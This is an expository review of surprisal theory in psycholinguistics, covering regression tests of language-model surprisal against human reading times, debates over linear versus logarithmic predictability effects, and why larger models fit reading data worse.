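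Assuming that the probabilities are the reader's own, which Cotterell calls the cognitivist assumption, doesn't solve the problem by itself. Cotterell points out that anyone can then attribute to the reader whatever probabilities fit the reading times.

### The corpus assumption

In Cotterell's view, surprisal theory avoided this emptiness for about two decades because researchers relied on a premise they rarely stated. This premise, which he calls the corpus assumption, is that the right $q$ is the distribution that produced the texts on which researchers train their models. A language model can approximate that distribution without using any reading times, so its probabilities are independent of the data they are meant to explain.

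The assumption that the probabilities in text are the right ones also implies that models that predict text better should eventually fit reading times better, and that a perfect model of the text should fit best. Cotterell proves that as the training text grows, a model's fit to human data converges on the fit of the best model in its family. The fit need not improve at every step, so a temporary decline would not refute the assumption. But several studies have found that the fit improves with model size only up to a point and then declines, even though the larger models predict text better. Cotterell concludes that the corpus assumption is false.

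This conclusion depends on the largest models being close to the true distribution of the text, which he calls plausible but not proven. It also covers only the corpora researchers have used so far. Models trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and on Reddit learn different probabilities, and a corpus of everyday conversation might still support the implication. Or people may speak and understand with the same internal model, in which case text would be a noisy record of readers' own expectations and the corpus assumption would be nearly right.

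Cotterell compares the theory's position with an old complaint that natural selection is circular. If "fitness" just means leaving many offspring, then "survival of the fittest" means only that those who reproduce most reproduce most. Karl Popper, who argued that scientific theories must be falsifiable, once called natural selection a "metaphysical research programme". In 1979 Susan Mills and John Beatty answered the complaint by defining fitness as a tendency to survive and reproduce that comes from an organism's build and behaviour in its environment. A biologist can then measure how well a moth's wings match the bark it rests on and predict which moths will leave more offspring, and the prediction can be wrong. Surprisal theory similarly needs some property of readers that researchers can establish before they look at reading times.

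### Deriving the probabilities from the reader's limits

Cotterell's main candidate is memory. In lossy-context surprisal, proposed by Richard Futrell, Edward Gibson and Levy, the reader predicts the next word from an imperfect memory of the text, with some words missing. Michael Hahn and colleagues calculated which words a reader with a fixed memory capacity should keep to predict best. Their predictions for sentences with one clause nested inside another differed sharply from those of ordinary surprisal, and three experiments confirmed their predictions. Cotterell acknowledges that this is only a partial solution, because the probabilities given the remembered words still came from GPT-2. William Timkey and Tal Linzen built the memory limit into the model itself, using a network that can retrieve very little from earlier in the sentence. It reproduced some of the interference people experience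 when similar words compete in memory.

Another option is to train models on roughly the amount and kind of language that children encounter, as the BabyLM project does. Cotterell argues that with so little text, the result depends heavily on the network's design, which would need its own justification, and that what children hear may not determine how adults read.

### Replies to the charge of emptiness

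Defenders of surprisal theory can point out that it describes only the problem a reader solves. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished this level of explanation from the procedure that solves the problem and the physical system that carries it out. In his scheme, the choice of language model seems to be a detail of the procedure. Cotterell accepts the distinction but argues that even a theory of the problem has to specify which probabilities it is about.

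A better reply draws on rational analysis, the idea that minds are well adapted to their surroundings. Readers who want to predict well should match the statistics of the language around them, so the corpus assumption was principled from the start, and departures from it reflect limited memory or attention. Cotterell welcomes this reply as a version of his own proposal. It works only if its defenders list those limits in advance, because otherwise they can explain any failure by adding another limit.

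The strongest reply to the charge that surprisal theory is tautological concerns how scientists test theories in general. Newton's second law, $F = ma$, also excludes nothing if "force" means whatever makes the equation come out right. It gains content from separate laws, such as gravitation, that determine the forces in advance. In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a theory by whether its repairs lead to new discoveries. Astronomers explained oddities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet and found Neptune. They tried the same with Mercury but never found the planet they had named Vulcan. Cotterell thinks recent psycholinguistics looks more like the search for Vulcan, citing a model that Japanese and Emirati researchers retrained on the reading times of garden-path sentences until its surprisals matched them.

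His example is less one-sided than he suggests. The retrained model also predicted the reading times of sentences it had not seen, including ordinary prose, which a restatement of the data could not do. The proof shows that some $q$ fits any set of difficulties, but not that a $q$ fitted to part of the data will fit the rest. Researchers can therefore test the theory by fitting the model to one set of sentences and checking its predictions on another. Accurate predictions would still not explain why the model has the probabilities it has.

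The same researchers share much of Cotterell's worry. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* warns that the theory may be unfalsifiable in practice and proposes two remedies. One is to restrict how researchers obtain the probabilities, for instance by allowing only natural text, in amounts a person could encounter. The other is to claim that readers really hold several analyses in mind with different probabilities, a claim that evidence from the brain could confirm or refute.

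They also looked for an effect their method could not reproduce. English speakers slow down at "attacked" in "the reporter that the senator attacked", compared with "the reporter that attacked the senator", and most researchers attribute this to memory. After retraining on such sentences, the best model reproduced only 22% of the slowdown, and in most cases the retrained models predicted ordinary reading times worse than before. Cotterell regards this as a limit of current methods that has no bearing on the theory, and the researchers concede that more training data might remove it.

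## Testing language-model surprisal against reading times

If each bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time, a language model's surprisals should help predict how long people spend on each word of an ordinary text. But long words and rare words also take longer to read, and both tend to have high surprisal. Researchers therefore test how much surprisal improves a prediction that already uses a word's length and frequency.

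### The regression test

The test requires a reading corpus, a set of recordings of many people reading the same texts. For the Provo corpus, 84 people read 55 short passages in front of an eye tracker. For the GECO corpus, 14 people read an entire novel by Agatha Christie. The Natural Stories corpus contains self-paced reading times from about 180 people for ten stories.

Eye tracking gives several reading times for each word. First fixation duration is how long the eyes first rest on the word. Gaze duration adds up all the rests before the eyes first leave the word, and total reading time also includes later returns. In *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) concentrate on gaze duration because they expect context to have little influence on the first fixation, and because later words can affect total reading time by sending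 the reader back. They average each word's times over all readers.

Next, the researchers run the text through a language model and add up the surprisals of the tokens in each word. They then fit two regressions, equations that predict a word's reading time as a weighted sum of its properties. The baseline regression uses the length and frequency of the word and of the two or three words before it. The earlier words are included because a difficult word often slows the reader on the words after it, an effect called spillover. The second regression adds the surprisals of the same words. Newer studies include more predictors in the baseline. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, also control for the word's position in its sentence, the product of length and frequency, and the word's probability given only the word before it.

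A regression with an extra predictor always fits the data it was fitted to at least as well as one without it, even if the predictor is random noise. Researchers therefore fit both regressions to nine tenths of the data and compare their predictions for the remaining tenth. They repeat this ten times, so that each tenth is held out once.

They compare the two regressions by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a regression gives to the times people actually took. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and σ is the same for both regressions, the average gain per word is

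$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(\text{baseline error}_i)^2 - (\text{error with surprisal}_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Researchers usually report the gain in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

As an invented example, take four held-out words from "The ferry passed the lighthouse quietly". Suppose σ is 40 milliseconds and each bit of surprisal beyond what is usual for a word of that length and frequency adds 3 milliseconds to its reading time. "Quietly" is 2 bits more surprising than usual, "lighthouse" is 1 bit more, and "ferry" and the second "the" are each 1 bit less.

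| Word | Measured time (ms) | Baseline prediction (ms) | Prediction with surprisal (ms) | Squared error, baseline | Squared error, with surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ferry | 265 | 230 | 227 | 1,225 | 1,444 |
| the | 130 | 170 | 167 | 1,600 | 1,369 |
| lighthouse | 215 | 245 | 248 | 900 | 1,089 |
| quietly | 290 | 240 | 246 | 2,500 | 1,936 |
| Sum | | | | 6,225 | 5,838 |

The sums differ by 387. Dividing by 2 × 40² = 3,200 and then by four words gives a gain of 0.03 nats per word, so the second regression gives the measured times about 3% more probability per word. Adding surprisal made the predictions for "ferry" and "lighthouse" slightly worse but improved the total. With only four words, the gain could easily be luck. To check this in real data, researchers randomly reverse the signs of the individual gains thousands of times and count how often the total is at least as large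 as the observed one.

### The evidence from ordinary texts

Smith and Levy (2013) analyzed eye-tracking data from ten people reading newspaper articles (the Dundee corpus) and self-paced reading times for passages of American English. They estimated each word's probability from the two words before it and fitted a smooth curve relating probability to reading time, without assuming the curve's shape. The curve was close to logarithmic from nearly certain words down to words with a probability of one in a million. Reading time rose by about 3.75 milliseconds per bit of surprisal, so a one-in-a-million word, with about 20 bits, takes about 75 milliseconds longer to read than a certain one.

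In 2018 Adam Goodkind and Klinton Bicknell compared language models of different quality and found that the fit between a model's surprisals and reading times improved linearly as its perplexity fell, meaning as it predicted text better (recounted in Michaelov and Levy, 2026, *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*). This gave researchers a good reason to use the most accurate model available, until the trend reversed for larger models.

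Nearly all of this early evidence came from English. Wilcox and colleagues tested surprisal against reading times in eleven languages from five families, including Korean, Turkish, Finnish and Hebrew. Between 29 and 54 native speakers of each language had read translations of the same twelve encyclopedia-style articles. The surprisals came from mGPT, a multilingual model trained on almost 100 billion words, and from smaller models that the team built separately for each language.

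Surprisal from mGPT improved predictions of gaze duration in all eleven languages. Gaze duration rose by 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit of surprisal in each language. Smith and Levy's figure falls within this range, although their simpler model generally gives higher surprisals. The previous word's surprisal added at most another 2 milliseconds per bit. Surprisal improved predictions most in Russian and Dutch and less in Spanish, English and Hebrew. Wilcox and colleagues could not explain these differences. Spanish and Italian are closely related, yet surprisal predicted reading much better in Italian, even when the models for both languages were trained on the same amount of text.

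Shain and colleagues assembled the largest English collection of reading data, with more than 2.2 million data points from six datasets. Three datasets used eye tracking, two used self-paced reading, and in the sixth, participants chose between the real next word and a distractor at every step. The team fitted its statistical models to half the data, tuned them on a quarter and compared them on the rest. They used a neural network to estimate how a word's influence fades over time, rather than assuming that it affects only the next one or two words.

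One study compared surprisal estimates from five models: a model that counts word sequences, a probabilistic grammar, GPT-2, and the larger GPT-J and GPT-3. All five predicted reading times. The smallest version of GPT-2 did best overall, although GPT-3 has more than a thousand times as many parameters.

Shain and colleagues also compared GPT-2 with cloze probabilities on the Provo corpus, the only one of the six for which people had guessed every word. GPT-2's surprisals predicted reading times better in every comparison, and the difference was significant for two of the three reading-time measures. Nair and Oh found the same advantage with other sentences, and the coarseness of cloze probabilities may explain it in both cases.

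### How much surprisal explains

Wilcox and colleagues found that adding mGPT surprisal improved predictions of gaze duration by 0.012 to 0.040 nats per word. If the errors are normally distributed and each regression has its own standard deviation, a gain of Δ nats reduces the unexplained variance by a fraction of $1 - e^{-2\Delta}$. Surprisal therefore explains roughly 2 to 8% of the variance that length and frequency leave unexplained.

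The share also depends on the reading task. *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* (Pimentel, Meister and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-2 on four English corpora and removed one word's surprisal at a time from the full regression. The percentages in the table come from applying the same formula to the paper's gains.

| Corpus | Method | Gain from the word's own surprisal (nats) | Share of remaining variance | Gain from the previous word's surprisal (nats) | Share of remaining variance |
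|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | self-paced | 0.0050 | 1.0% | 0.0258 | 5.0% |
| Natural Stories | self-paced | 0.0154 | 3.0% | 0.0105 | 2.1% |
| Provo | eye tracking | 0.0322 | 6.2% | 0.0083 | 1.6% |
| Dundee | eye tracking | 0.0089 | 1.8% | 0.0025 | 0.5% |

In the Brown data, readers slowed down mostly on the word after a surprising one. This delayed effect is a known weakness of self-paced reading, where people can press the key before they have finished with a word. A baseline that leaves out spillover from earlier words would attribute some of the delay to the wrong word.

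These percentages are for reading times averaged over many readers, which removes much of the variation between people and between moments. Surprisal explains a much smaller share of the variation in how long one person spends on one word. The average effect is also small in absolute terms. At 3 milliseconds per bit, a word with 10 bits of surprisal takes 24 milliseconds longer to read than a word with 2 bits, about a tenth of a typical fixation.

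Other measures from language models add far less. Riccio and Maturo tested how late in a model's layers the prediction of a word forms, using eight English corpora with 81,957 analysed words. Readers spent longer on words whose prediction formed late, but adding this measure improved the fit to reading times by only 0.00026 nats per word, and the gain varied so much between corpora that it may be zero in a new one.

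### Whether effort follows probability or its logarithm

Brothers and Kuperberg (2021), in *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, object that studies of ordinary text cannot separate predictability from the variables correlated with it. Smith and Levy calculated each word's probability from the two words before it, and such probabilities have a correlation of about 0.8 with word frequency. Recognition time depends on the logarithm of frequency, so an imperfect control for frequency could make the effect of predictability look logarithmic too.

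Brothers and Kuperberg therefore ran a controlled experiment with the sentences that Nair and Oh later reused, such as the three that lead to "glasses". Within each set, the words just before and after the critical word are identical. The critical word's cloze probabilities of 91%, 20% and 1% correspond to surprisals of 0.1, 2.3 and 6.6 bits. If reading effort increases linearly with surprisal, the drop from 20% to 1% should add about twice as much effort as the drop from 91% to 20%. If effort instead decreases linearly with probability, the drop from 91% to 20% should add almost four times as much effort as the drop from 20% to 1%, because it is 71 percentage points rather than 19.

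In a self-paced reading experiment, 216 people read the critical word and the two words after it in an average of 933 milliseconds when the critical word was highly predictable, 953 when it was moderately predictable and 957 when it was unpredictable. Reading time therefore rose by 20 milliseconds between the first two conditions and by only 4 between the last two, as the linear account predicts. The difference between these increases was statistically significant, though each estimate had a margin of error of about 7 milliseconds.

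In a second experiment, 36 students heard the beginning of a sentence and named a picture of the missing word. The average naming times were 424, 597 and 644 milliseconds, so the successive differences were 173 and 47 milliseconds. The linear curve fitted better for all 36 students. Brothers and Kuperberg then pooled eight earlier eye-tracking experiments with 218 readers in total, and again found a nearly straight line.

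One objection is that cloze probabilities are unreliable for words that are unlikely in context, where the two accounts differ most. Nobody in the cloze task supplied "hose" after "Over at the loading dock they needed a long" or "farm" after "My uncle is installing solar panels on his". But the probabilities estimated for these two words from word counts differ by a factor of 250, or 8 bits, which is more than the whole range of the experiment. Brothers and Kuperberg found that adding such estimates to cloze probability did not improve their predictions, and neither did adding probabilities from a 2016 neural language model. This is evidence against large hidden differences among unlikely words only if those models estimate the probabilities well, and the neural model's probabilities had a correlation of just 0.36 with the human ones.

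When Shain and colleagues reanalyzed the self-paced data with GPT-2's probabilities, the logarithmic curve fitted better than the linear one. GPT-2 also predicted the reading times as well as the original cloze probabilities did. In the Provo corpus, the logarithmic curve fitted better even with cloze probabilities. The linear result therefore depended on both the choice of probabilities and the particular sentences.

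In *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic*, Buggy, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran a direct replication, recording the eye movements of people reading Brothers and Kuperberg's own sentences. Shain was one of the four researchers. They found a logarithmic curve for first fixation and gaze durations, clearest with GPT-2's probabilities. The odds that readers skipped a word also seemed to follow a logarithmic curve. Since the sentences were the same, uncontrolled differences between texts cannot explain the result. The picture-naming experiment remains the best evidence for a linear curve, but naming a picture, unlike reading, requires the participant to produce the word.

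Some researchers have instead found a curve steeper than a logarithm, so that each additional bit of surprisal slows reading more than the last. In the comparison by Shain and colleagues, the evidence favoured a steeper curve for the larger models GPT-J and GPT-3, and for the self-paced reading times from Natural Stories. They suspect that GPT-3's training text included the stories and articles that participants read, since all of them are available online. A model that has partly memorized a text underestimates how surprising the text's rare words are to a reader, so the delays at those words are matched with too few bits and the curve looks steeper than it is.

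Across all datasets and models, the plain logarithm of a word's probability predicted reading times better than every fixed alternative the team tried, and a regression that could fit any curve did no better. Wilcox and colleagues also found no significant advantage for a flexible curve in any language they tested. But curves that departed slightly from the logarithm fitted almost as well, so reading data are much stronger evidence against a linear relationship with probability than against these small departures.

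Even if reading times are logarithmic in a word's probability, it remains unclear at what stage of reading predictability affects them. Readers pick up some letters of the next word before their eyes reach it. In some experiments, a different word or random letters appear in its place until the eyes arrive, and predictability then no longer affects first fixation or gaze duration. This suggests that expectations mainly help people recognize words they can only partly see, which is hard to reconcile with Levy's account of readers updating an interpretation. Shain and colleagues reply that predictability strongly affects self-paced reading, where there is no preview, and that its effects on later eye-movement measures and the N400 persist after a false preview. They add that constantly misleading previews may teach participants to rely less on prediction.

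### What counts as a word

Researchers who add up token surprisals assume that the tokens line up with the words whose reading times they measure. Oh and Schuler described a problem with spaces. Another problem is that a model can produce the same word from different sequences of tokens, such as "wasp" from "was" and "p" or from "w" and "asp". Pimentel and colleagues count only the sequence that GPT-2's tokenizer would choose, which slightly underestimates the word's probability.

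Punctuation also complicates the comparison between surprisal and reading times. Eye-tracking corpora usually split text at spaces, so "end," is one item, and its total surprisal includes the comma's. Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* that no fixed rule about characters can solve this, because a comma ends a clause in "end, he said" but belongs to the number in "1,000". Several recent studies dropped words with punctuation attached, although readers are known to pause around commas.

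Kiegeland and colleagues also object to Oh and Schuler's treatment of spaces. It makes "Hale" in "Levy cited Hale" a different unit from "Hale" in "Hale cited Levy", because only the first has a space in front of it, although a reader sees the same name. Kiegeland and colleagues propose that researchers first choose the units they want to study and then calculate each unit's probability by adding up the probabilities the model gives to every token sequence that spells it.

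A researcher may want the surprisal of only part of a word, such as its first three letters, which readers can often see before they look directly at the word. GPT-2 splits the start of "Predictive" into "P" and "redict", so its token probabilities do not directly give the surprisal of "Pre". *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (2024) therefore defines surprisal for any stretch of characters, given all the characters before it.

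Kiegeland and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by reanalyzing the raw eye movements of 46 people reading twelve English texts. They assigned each fixation to individual characters, then repeated the regression test with GPT-2 for four kinds of unit: tokens, characters, words split at spaces, and words split by linguists' rules for punctuation and contractions. For both kinds of word, surprisal significantly improved the prediction of gaze duration and total reading time. For single characters it never did, which is unsurprising because readers seldom look at each letter separately.

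The results for first fixation duration were less stable. When words were split at spaces, surprisal had a significant effect if each word included the space after it, but not if it included the space before it. Whether a study of first fixations finds an effect could therefore depend on a detail that many papers don't report.

The gains for different units are not comparable, because changing the unit also changes the number of observations, the lengths and frequencies of the units, and the preceding units used as spillover controls. A larger gain for tokens than for words would therefore not show that people read in tokens.

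### Frequency and neighbouring words

In surprisal theory, a word's frequency should affect reading times only through the word's probability in context. A good language model already takes frequency into account, so adding frequency to a regression that includes surprisal should not improve its predictions, but it often does. In *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal* (2021), Goodkind and Bicknell extended this finding to short sequences of words. They found that statistics about neighbouring words predicted reading times even after controlling for surprisal given the full context, and concluded that classic surprisal theory cannot explain this.

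The effects of word frequency and surprisal are hard to separate because frequent words also tend to be predictable, so a regression can assign much of their shared effect to either. Michaelov and Levy cite a 2024 analysis by Opedal and colleagues in which frequency alone accounted for much of the apparent effect of surprisal. Poor measures of frequency add to the problem. Many studies use a standard word list that ignores punctuation and whose frequencies may not match those in the text the language model learned from. Kiegeland and colleagues instead had GPT-2 generate text and measured how often it produced each unit, so that frequency and surprisal came from the same model.

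The Spanish study *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) found that surprisal and frequency had separate effects. Its eye-tracking analysis also varied how much preceding text mGPT received. After controls for frequency and length, the standardized effect of surprisal on total reading time was 0.073 with 20 words of context, 0.062 with ten, 0.057 with five and 0.050 with three. More than two thirds of the effect remained with only three words of context.

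Michaelov and Levy argue that reading times depend mostly on short word sequences. They counted words and word sequences in six text collections, the largest with trillions of tokens, and correlated the resulting surprisals with reading times for 2,449 words of the Provo corpus. A word's frequency and its probability after one preceding word correlated most strongly with reading time, and each additional word of context lowered the correlation. Unlike the regression test, these correlations do not hold word length constant. Frequent words are usually short, so frequency's higher correlation may come partly from length.

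Michaelov and Levy's explanation is that readers may have time only for a quick prediction from the last word or two. People usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the eyes need at least 110 milliseconds to prepare each jump, so a reader must begin preparing to leave a word within about 450 milliseconds of first seeing the word before it. At that point the brain is still in the period of the N400, a brain response that many researchers associate with retrieving the earlier word's meaning, and has probably not finished fitting that word into the sentence. Michaelov and Levy accept that longer contexts also influence reading but think the effect is hard to detect in ordinary prose.

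An effect of word frequency beyond surprisal does not necessarily mean that readers track frequency separately. If a language model gives rare words higher probabilities than people do, its surprisals for those words will be too low, and adding frequency to the regression will partly correct the error. The extra effect could then come from the model's poor estimates of readers' expectations, which would not contradict surprisal theory.

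### Uncertainty before the word arrives

Surprisal depends on the word that appears, so it can affect reading only after the reader has begun to identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues estimate that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from the eye to the brain, and that the eyes need about 125 milliseconds to prepare a jump. A word's surprisal can therefore change the time spent on it only from about 175 milliseconds after the eyes land, when an ordinary fixation is nearly over. Unless the reader has recognized the word before the eyes land on it, at least part of the timing must be decided before surprisal can affect it.

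Entropy, by contrast, is available before the word appears. Pimentel and colleagues suggest four ways it could affect reading. Readers might skip a word they feel sure of, plan how long to spend on a word based on how hard they expect it to be, start processing likely words early, or find it tiring to keep many possibilities in mind.

Adding entropy to a regression that already contained surprisal improved predictions in three of the four corpora, by 0.0015 nats per word for Brown, 0.0025 for Dundee and 0.0089 for Natural Stories. It did not improve predictions for Provo. These figures all use entropy over GPT-2's next token, the shortcut that Clark and colleagues later avoided.

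A variant of entropy that gives more weight to unlikely alternatives, $2 \log_2 \sum_w \sqrt{p(w)}$, worked better. Suppose one word has a probability of 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each in one context, while two words have probabilities of 0.757 and 0.243 in another. Ordinary entropy is 0.80 bits in both contexts, but the variant is 1.92 bits in the first and 0.89 in the second because more words are possible in the first. In the Natural Stories and Dundee corpora, the variant predicted reading times better than surprisal did, so readers may prepare for a word according to how many continuations seem possible.

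Much of the effect in eye tracking comes from skipping. Pimentel and colleagues counted skipped words as taking zero milliseconds. In the Dundee data, readers skipped words more often when entropy was low, and the surprisal of the actual word did not help predict skipping. When the researchers removed skipped words, the variant of entropy no longer beat surprisal in Dundee, although adding it to surprisal still helped slightly. They also tested whether readers who had set aside too little time for a word made up for it on the next one, and found no convincing sign of this in the times for words that readers looked at.

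Wilcox and colleagues found a similar but weak effect across languages. With mGPT, adding entropy to surprisal improved the prediction of gaze duration in eight of eleven languages, but the improvement was significant only in English, Greek and Turkish. Replacing surprisal with entropy made the predictions worse in seven languages. Gaze duration therefore seems to depend on both how uncertain readers are about the next word and how unexpected that word is, and in most languages the word's unexpectedness matters more.

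## Why more accurate language models fit reading times worse

In 2018 Goodkind and Bicknell found that surprisal predicts reading times better when it comes from a language model with lower perplexity, which suggested that more accurate models would always describe readers better. But around 2021, researchers studying Japanese and English found that the fit peaked during training. In 2022 Byung-Doh Oh, Christian Clark and William Schuler found that the largest of four GPT-2 models fitted reading times worst and the smallest fitted them best. Researchers now use the term inverse scaling for this pattern, in which models that predict text better fit human data worse beyond a certain point.

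### The point where the trend reverses

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested how general the reversal was by comparing seventeen models from three families: four GPT-2, five GPT-Neo and eight OPT models. All are transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and they range from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters. Oh and Schuler ran the regression test on self-paced reading times from the Natural Stories corpus and eye movements from the Dundee corpus. In every family and on both corpora, the smallest model improved the predictions most, and each larger model improved them less than the next smaller one.

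OPT models fitted reading times better than GPT-2 models of similar size even though they predicted text better, possibly because they were trained on about 180 billion tokens rather than 15 billion. GPT-Neo models, trained on about 247 billion, fitted no better than OPT. Small models trained from scratch for earlier studies generally fitted worse than any of these families. Fit therefore seems to improve with accuracy at first and then worsen.

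The Pythia models helped to show when in training the fit to reading times starts to worsen, because they all trained on the same text in the same order and their developers saved copies throughout. Oh and Schuler (2023) tested eight of these models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Most fitted reading times best after 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, and at that point size made no consistent difference. By the end of training, after about 300 billion tokens, the larger the model, the worse it fitted.

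Oh and Schuler then trained eight models no larger than the smallest Pythia. At the end of training, a model with two layers fitted best and smaller ones fitted worse, so a model can also be too weak to fit reading times well. Across both experiments, perplexity and fit followed a single curve regardless of model size. The exact perplexity at which fit peaks is less certain, because these regressions did not control for word frequency.

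This decline in fit is one reason Cotterell rejects the corpus assumption. Riccio and Maturo still found it in 2026, when they tested ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models on eight English corpora. In 18 of 24 combinations of model family and corpus, surprisal improved predictions of reading times less as model size increased. Nearly all of this evidence comes from native speakers reading English.

### Whether the models had already seen the texts

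Shain and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's training data included the experimental texts, and larger models memorize more of their training data. If memorizing the test texts caused inverse scaling, the effect would come from the choice of reading materials and would reveal little about how models and people predict.

Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025, *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*) checked whether the passages in five English reading corpora appear in language models' training data. For each passage, they searched for the longest run of tokens that also appears in Pythia's training text or in a public reconstruction of GPT-2's. Only the Provo corpus had passages that appeared in full, and most of those appeared fewer than ten times among billions of tokens. In the other corpora, the longest shared run was short compared with the passage.

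They then selected about 21 billion tokens of Pythia's training text that shared no run of more than 11 tokens with any passage, and trained three new models on them, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters. The larger models fitted reading times worse on all five corpora. To simulate severe leakage, they then trained the same models a little further on the reading passages. This lowered both perplexity and fit, especially for the larger models. Leakage can therefore exaggerate inverse scaling, but inverse scaling also occurs without it.

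The search would miss paraphrases of the test passages, and the new models are much smaller than those that led researchers to suspect memorization. But if inverse scaling appears in models this small, trained on text this free of test passages, memorization cannot be its main cause.

### The words behind the decline

Better predictions can make the fit worse because the regression uses a single rate, in milliseconds per bit, for all words. In an invented example, three words slow readers by 30, 30 and 12 milliseconds. A smaller model gives them 10, 10 and 4 bits of surprisal, so a rate of 3 milliseconds per bit matches all three times. A larger model has learned that the second word, "Presley", usually follows "Elvis", so it gives that word only 4 bits and leaves the other two unchanged. The rate that minimizes the larger model's squared errors is about 3.55 milliseconds per bit, which matches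 none of the three times.

| Word | Extra reading time (ms) | Smaller model (bits) | Prediction at 3 ms per bit | Larger model (bits) | Prediction at 3.95 ms per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presley | 30 | 10 | 30 | 4 | 15.8 |
| lantern | 30 | 10 | 30 | 9 | 35.6 |
| might | 12 | 4 | 12 | 3.5 | 13.8 |

The prediction for the name is now far too low. The regression has raised the rate to compensate, so the predictions for the other two words are too high.

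Oh and Schuler found this pattern when they looked for the words that contributed most to the decline in their seventeen models. Names were prominent among these words in both corpora and all three model families, followed by other nouns and adjectives. For these groups, the largest model's average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits below the smallest model's, and the regressions predicted reading times that were too short. For words such as "might" and "could", the models differed by less than 1 bit, and the regressions using the larger GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models predicted times that were too long. Names may fit especially badly because people read them more slowly than common nouns, while a model can easily predict the second half of a name from the first. People may slow down because a name brings many associations to mind.

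The common factor seems to be word rarity. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, tested the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Pythia families on four reading corpora, with word frequency included in the baseline. They divided the corpora's words into fifths by frequency. In every corpus, fit to reading times declined most steeply with model size for the rarest fifth, where the larger models' surprisals were lowest relative to the smaller models'.

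In copies of the Pythia models saved during training, all the models mainly learn to predict frequent words in the first 256 steps. Up to step 1,000, models of all sizes also improve on rarer words at about the same pace, and the errors in predicting reading times for those words shrink. From step 2,000, the larger models become better than the smaller ones at predicting rare words. Their surprisals keep falling, and the reading-time errors grow again, faster for the larger models. The training text and the size of the model thus both contribute to surprisals for rare words that are too low for human readers.

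Michaelov and Levy cite a 2025 study by Oh and Schuler in which the frequencies of words and word pairs improved predictions of reading times more when the language model was more accurate. This supports the suspicion that word frequency improves regressions partly by correcting surprisals that are too low.

### A resemblance to simple word counts

Michaelov and Levy propose that the best-fitting models are those whose predictions are closest to predictions based on counts of short word sequences. During training, language models of every design first match the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples, before they learn more complicated patterns. If reading times depend mostly on the last word or two, a model should fit them best when its predictions match the frequencies of pairs and triples.

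To test this, Michaelov and Levy took copies of the Pythia models from different points in training. For each copy, they measured how strongly its surprisals correlated with surprisals from word counts and with reading times in the Provo corpus. Across the copies, the two correlations rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.993 for word pairs and gaze duration. This correlation was never below 0.96 when they repeated the test with a reproduction of GPT-2, a set of 22 models called Gemstone, and the GECO corpus.

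These high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two quantities that rise early in training and fall later will correlate strongly, whatever the cause. The data are compatible with Oh and Schuler's account, since a model that is becoming too good at predicting rare words is also moving away from simple word counts. The comparisons again do not control for word length.

When Michaelov and Levy estimated word probabilities from counts in larger text collections, the probabilities for single words and word pairs correlated very slightly better with reading times, while those for longer sequences tended to correlate worse. More text therefore worsens the fit only for estimates that use longer contexts, which become more accurate than a reader's expectations. The best-fitting neural models still correlated slightly better with reading times than raw counts did, possibly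 because they estimate rare word combinations more sensibly or because they capture similarities in meaning.

Word counts also fail where a sentence depends on words further back. *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026) is a reading-time dataset in which a verb follows its subject immediately or after four or nine other words. Surprisal from sequences of up to five words did not help predict reading times at the verb. Michaelov and Levy's proposal is about ordinary prose, so this result does not contradict it.

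### Knowledge that readers lack

Oh and Linzen describe large models as superhuman predictors, partly because the models have learned from far more text than people have, up to 15 trillion words compared with 100 million for a 12-year-old. The models also forget far less of it. For example, one passage in the Provo corpus names the astronomer Carrington. At that point, Llama 3 gave high probabilities to astronomers' names, including Carrington's, which most readers probably couldn't have predicted.

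Facts are only part of this advantage. A model can also store idioms such as "spill the beans" from many dialects and kinds of writing, and long stretches of famous documents such as the Declaration of Independence. Most readers know only the beginnings of such documents at best. A model can sometimes memorize a text after training on it only a handful of times.

If excess knowledge causes the poor fit, a model whose knowledge matches the reader's should do better. Oh and Linzen cite a 2026 study in which Škrjanec and Demberg gave language models extra training on specialized text, such as biology and physics textbooks. Some extra training helped the models predict the reading times of readers with expertise in the subject, but too much made the predictions worse. This is better evidence than a comparison between large and small models, because the study matched the models' knowledge to that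 of particular readers.

Another approach makes a model less confident without removing any knowledge. Researchers can flatten a model's probabilities, giving unlikely words more probability and likely words less, and Oh and Linzen cite evidence that this improves the fit to human data. They also suggest changing training so that a model gets some credit for plausible alternatives to the actual word, such as other cities in place of Tupelo. A third suggestion is to delete facts that most readers do not know, using methods designed to correct a model's errors.

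The most direct remedy is to train on less text. Ethan Wilcox and others argue for this in *Bigger is not always better: The importance of human-scale language modeling for psycholinguistics* (2025). If a model has processed only as much language as a person encounters, its successes cannot come from having more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The kind of text also matters. Michaelov and Levy, citing the same article, point out that children learn mainly from speech, often speech addressed to them, while developers choose written text that makes models perform well.

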